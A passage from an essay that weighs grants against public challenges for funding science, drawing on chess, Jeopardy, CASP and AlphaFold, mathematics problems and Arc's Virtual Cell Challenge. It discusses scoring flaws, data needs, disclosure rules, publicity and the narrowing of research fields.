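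Grants and contests can also produce benefits besides the solution. Grants train students, whom companies may later hire, and a contest can show a whole field which ideas don't work. These benefits would be hard to measure, and leaving them out of a comparison doesn't obviously favour either method.

For the protein problem, the model's most serious omission is that grants can make a challenge winnable. The model takes the firm's 60% chance of success as given, but DeepMind's chances depended on an archive of structures that governments had largely paid for. If a lack of public data cut *q* from 0.6 to 0.06, the challenge at λ = 0.3 would lose about 7. Paying for the data would then be worth far more than the formula implies for any grant, because the data would raise the firm's chance of success.

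## When naming a challenge worked better than paying for the solution

Nobody can know the numbers in such a model for a new problem, but past cases give some idea of them. In this table, a firm "enters" when it first puts people to work on the problem. DeepMind did so two years before it competed at CASP.

| | Chess | Jeopardy | CASP | Open mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who named it | Researchers, from 1950; Edward Fredkin fixed the terms in 1980 | IBM | Two academics, in 1994 | Mathematicians, from 1900 |
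| Who refereed | Officials whom IBM paid | The show's producers | Independent assessors | Proof-checking software and mathematicians |
| Running cost | $115,000 in prizes | Nothing to the public | About $17 million to 2020 | Very little, plus $7 million set aside for Clay's prizes |
| Earlier public investment | Small; no total | About $29 million on information retrieval, plus AQUAINT | About $17 billion on structures; $350 million to $700 million on prediction | A century of academic salaries |
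| Firm's spending | About $5 million, perhaps more | About $12 million in salaries | $12 million to $48 million on staff | Several million dollars on Navier-Stokes; up to $4 million on 4,000 problems |
| Years from naming to entry | 9 | About 3 | 22 | About 25, from Clay's list |
| Years from entry to success | 8 | 4 | 4 | About 1 |
| What became public | A technical paper and the game logs | Papers on the design | Method, code and over 200 million predicted structures | Proofs, but not the models |
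| What the firm did next | Retired the machine | Sold Watson products, then its health business | Built AlphaFold 3, then broke up the team | Still working on it |

Fredkin and CASP's founders set their tests without knowing who would pass them, whereas IBM picked Jeopardy for itself. Watson therefore shows what a firm looks for when it can choose freely, not that a public body drew one in by naming a problem. IBM chose a game with millions of viewers, an exact score and thousands of old clues to practise on. It also started within about three years, but it could pick a problem that already looked ready to be solved, whereas a public funder has to name the problem it cares about and may wait decades.

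### An obvious win and a sound score

An obvious win helps a firm, especially one that wants customers to notice, but firms have managed without one. IBM liked chess and Jeopardy partly because anybody could see who had won. Few people outside biology know what a GDT_TS of 92 means, and most of the 4,000 mathematics problems OpenAI tried were obscure even to other mathematicians, so DeepMind and OpenAI needed a verdict that experts would accept and journalists would repeat.

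A score that shows partial progress is more important. IBM could see from chess ratings how far it still had to go, and DeepMind could see the same from CASP's scores. Mathematics is the exception, since a proof either works or doesn't, but most of OpenAI's attempts cost it $1,000 or less. A company that has to pay a team for four or eight years needs some sign that it is getting closer, so a score for partial progress is probably necessary only for slow, expensive problems.

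A flawed score can mislead every competitor. This happened when the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to repeat CASP's success with its Virtual Cell Challenge, launched in June 2025. Competitors had to predict how the activity of a human cell's genes would change when researchers turned down one of them. Arc ran the experiment for 300 genes. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), it released the results for 150 as training data, used 50 for a public ranking and kept 100 for the final test. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. That was over ten times the number of groups at CASP in 2024.

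Some entrants in Arc's Virtual Cell Challenge discovered that they could multiply their scores by rescaling their predictions, for instance by spreading the numbers further apart. The blog post *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that random data rescaled this way sometimes beat the best models. Arc added a second ranking based on seven measures.

A deeper problem is that turning down one gene often causes many of the same changes as turning down another. Suppose, with invented figures, that this shared response accounts for 90% of the variation and effects specific to each gene account for 10%. A program that predicts the same response every time could explain 90% of the variation without distinguishing one gene from another. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) warns that such predictions can score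 well on common measures, and notes that simple methods often do as well as elaborate models. A firm could spend years improving such a score without learning much biology.

In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Lapierre doesn't blame Arc, because such a contest is extremely hard to run. Arc made the task harder for 2026. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants get no training set and must make predictions for six cell types in which they have never seen a gene turned down.

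Success was easier to judge in CASP, because a predicted protein structure can be compared with the measured one. Every challenge on which a firm spent heavily had a result that most experts accepted, so a sound test seems necessary to attract such spending.

### Data, methods and what a firm can add

In most of these cases the firm finished work that was nearly ready. DeepMind had 170,000 measured structures and academic work on co-evolution. IBM's Watson team had methods from a government programme, and OpenAI started its work on Navier-Stokes from an approach that two Spanish mathematicians had found. For chess, Feng-hsiung Hsu had to design a new chip, but he used it to speed up a method that already worked.

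Contests without enough data have gone badly. At CASP in 2024, nearly every prediction of an RNA structure failed unless there was a similar known structure to copy. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives an example from sociology. Entrants in the 2017 Fragile Families contest tried to predict how the lives of American children would turn out, but the data were too sparse for the machine-learning models of the time.

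Good data and methods therefore seem necessary to win a challenge but not to start one, since CASP began with too little of either. It is hard to know in advance when a problem is nearly ready to be solved.

A challenge should also do better when the solution requires something that firms have and universities lack. IBM and DeepMind mainly added experienced people who worked full time on one goal for years. Computing power mattered less, since the final training of AlphaFold 2 was cheap and students built Deep Thought with borrowed equipment. The firm's own computing clearly mattered only in mathematics, where OpenAI ran thousands of agents at once.

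This condition helps but is not necessary, since academics can win a challenge by themselves, as a Chinese team did in several parts of CASP in 2026. It matters when a funder chooses between a challenge and a grant, because a firm that brings nothing special only saves the funder money.

### What the firm gains and what the public gets

Deep Blue earned IBM nothing directly, and OpenAI can't sell a proof. The firms expected publicity, recruits or a hard test of their own technology. Nvidia sponsors the Virtual Cell Challenge, along with 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics, which make equipment for reading genes. All three sell products that the competitors use, so they can benefit no matter who wins.

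Driverless cars are a counterexample to this condition, because Google hoped to make money from the solution itself. The makers of the pneumococcal vaccine also had a product to sell, at a price that donors had promised to top up. Side benefits are therefore necessary only when the solution won't earn enough, though that is true of most scientific problems. A firm gets most of the publicity from its first win, which is why IBM refused Kasparov a rematch. A sponsor who relies on publicity should therefore expect one solution and little maintenance.

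Rules that force disclosure are harder to judge. According to Koch and Peterson, when DARPA set up the common task framework in the 1980s, the winner got a grant but every competitor had to share its methods. DARPA could insist on this because the competitors needed its money. CASP has less leverage, and it did not require DeepMind to publish the full method and code that the company released in 2021.

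Stricter rules can keep firms away, as the ARC Prize's rules have kept away OpenAI and Anthropic. The Arc Institute made sharing code voluntary in its Virtual Cell Challenge to avoid this. Hani Goodarzi, one of the organisers, told Chen that much of the research happens in companies and that he wanted to "minimize the friction for everyone to come in".

A challenge clearly doesn't have to force disclosure to attract a firm or produce a solution. The evidence that a mild disclosure rule helps the public comes mostly from one case, the first AlphaFold, which other groups could quickly reproduce after DeepMind's talks at CASP, and DeepMind may have wanted to give those talks anyway. A sponsor might do better to let anyone compete but withhold the title until the winner has published enough for others to repeat the result.

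These judgements rest on very few cases. The table has only four columns, while six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. One success without a condition shows that it isn't necessary, but four successes are too few to show that any condition is. No case has yet contradicted three of the conditions: a sound test, nearly sufficient data and methods, and some gain for the firm.

### Getting people to enter

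Potential entrants also have to hear about a challenge. Since 2022, Wen-Chin Huang of Nagoya University and colleagues have run a yearly contest in which programs predict how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. Huang (2025), in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities*, reports that 22 teams entered in 2022, 10 in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. The organisers did not actively promote the contest through mailing lists or social media in 2023 and 2024.

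The contest averaged 23 teams in the years with publicity and 9 in the years without. Publicity probably doesn't explain all the difference. In the two years with publicity, the organisers also put more work into starter software, and in 2025 they added music to the contest. In 2023 they provided no official training data for two of the three tasks. Huang also thinks some tasks were hard to explain.

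Four rounds of a small contest are weak evidence about what would attract Google, but they suggest that a funder shouldn't expect entries just from publishing a problem.

### When to pay instead

Direct funding is the better choice when experts can't agree on how to score a solution. The Alignment Research Center's contest on latent knowledge produced no solution, and "conquering complexity" never had a test. Researchers with a grant can work on defining the question, and might eventually write a test that others can use.

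Paying for the solution is also better when the data are missing. Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) warn in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* that blind challenges for programs that simulate matter atom by atom take a lot of work and money, particularly if someone has to make new measurements. CASP avoids most of this expense because laboratories measure proteins anyway. In other fields, the funder may have to pay for the measurements first.

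Some work produces its main benefit only after decades. The Protein Data Bank opened 49 years before AlphaFold 2 won at CASP. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 49 years away keeps about 23% of its value. At 10%, which is closer to the return a company might want on a risky investment, it keeps less than 1%. No firm would have built the archive to make AlphaFold possible, and a contest in 1971 would have had only seven structures to draw on.

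Upkeep also needs steady funding. The Protein Data Bank turns 55 in 2026, as PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* notes, and its staff still have to check every new structure. Lean's mathematical library and CASP need similar maintenance. A firm may pay for a while, as DeepMind did for CASP, but it gets little credit for maintaining something that already works.

People often prefer contests because grants are slow, but a funder can partly fix that. Chen describes Impetus Grants, which offer up to $500,000 for longevity research, with a decision within three weeks. Their founder, Martin Borch Jensen, also arranged for a journal to publish results from failed projects, so researchers can learn which ideas don't work, as they can from a contest. Applications rose from a few hundred in the first round to a thousand in the second.

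### Would the firms have come anyway?

Most of these firms had reasons to do something similar without a challenge. IBM might have hired the chess team anyway, and Hassabis had long wanted to simulate a cell. Nobody has measured how much any firm spent because of a challenge. The best evidence that announcing a challenge changes what people work on is the modest rise in patents that accompanied the Victorian farm-machinery medals, but most of those inventors had far less money than IBM.

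But a cheap challenge can be worth its cost even if the firm would have entered the field eventually without it. Hassabis counted over 2 million users of AlphaFold's database by the end of 2024. Suppose one in ten of them uses it in a given year and saves ten hours by doing so. If their time is worth $75 an hour ($150,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours), the database would save $150 million a year. CASP cost about $17 million to run up to 2020, so it would have paid for itself by bringing AlphaFold forward by six weeks. If each person saved one hour instead of ten, CASP would have needed to bring it forward by about 14 months.

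The hours are guesses, and the sum leaves out the time of CASP's unpaid assessors and entrants. It also leaves out whatever DeepMind's team would otherwise have done. Still, CASP gave the team deadlines and a result that biologists believed, which probably saved at least a few months.

This reply works only because CASP was cheap. A sponsor who puts up $100 million needs much better evidence that the money will change what firms do.

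### Does one score narrow a field?

Rodney Brooks warned in 1996 that researchers crowd into whichever approach is winning, and some data now support him. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from AI research and policy, and searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues for terms linked to five approaches. From 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) multiplied. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

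Koch and Peterson partly blame the way AI researchers judge one another. If a paper has to beat the best score, the safest plan is to take the leading method and improve it slightly. Researchers then have less reason to care whether a method is simple, easy to explain or able to learn from few examples. Machine learning papers used to include graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that needed few of them. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that the two trends reinforced each other, because the inner workings of large neural networks are so hard to understand that judging them in other ways became more difficult.

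Their history also shows that scores alone don't narrow the range of methods in a field. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules, then won easily the next year. For about 25 years after that, several families of methods went in and out of favour. The range narrowed after graphics chips and very large datasets gave neural networks an advantage that other methods couldn't match. *Position* (2025) reports a defence of benchmarks by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who points out that they allow any method that improves the score. That openness let AlexNet's three outsiders win, but it helps a university group less if the group can't afford the computing.

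How much the narrowing matters depends on what the sponsor wanted. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein can use AlphaFold without caring how it works. Koch and Peterson say AlphaFold has brought scientists no closer to understanding how proteins fold, and CASP never scored entrants on that understanding.

Sponsors can reduce the damage by using several complementary tests instead of one ranking and by planning how to retire old ones, as Behler and colleagues recommend. They also see blind challenges as a useful addition to permanent public benchmarks, whose test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. They suggest that the winner of each challenge should organise the next one and not compete in it. This would rule out the arrangement at IBM's chess match, where one company competed in the event and paid for it, but it might also make firms less keen to win.

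### Who decides what happens next

A sponsor who names a challenge can't tell a firm when to start, what to build afterwards or when to stop. DARPA wanted driverless military convoys, but Google went on to build driverless taxis. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 but restricted the use of AlphaFold 3.

Governments have also lost influence over AI research as firms have come to outspend them. Koch and Peterson estimate that the American government spent over $6 billion on it in 2022, compared with at least $20 billion by Google, Microsoft and Meta. The language researcher Kenneth Church told them that "NIST no longer matters." *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who build and benefit from AI systems also decide how to judge them.

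Public bodies have good reason to keep running tests like CASP. CASP's organisers did not control DeepMind, but they could change the targets once single proteins became too easy. Paying for research doesn't guarantee a good direction either, as NIH found with the Protein Structure Initiative.

The complaint about timing has no such answer. The chess challenge was met 17 years after it was named and the protein structure challenge after 26, and no sponsor could have predicted either figure. If a vaccine has to be ready during an epidemic, the funder should pay someone to start now.
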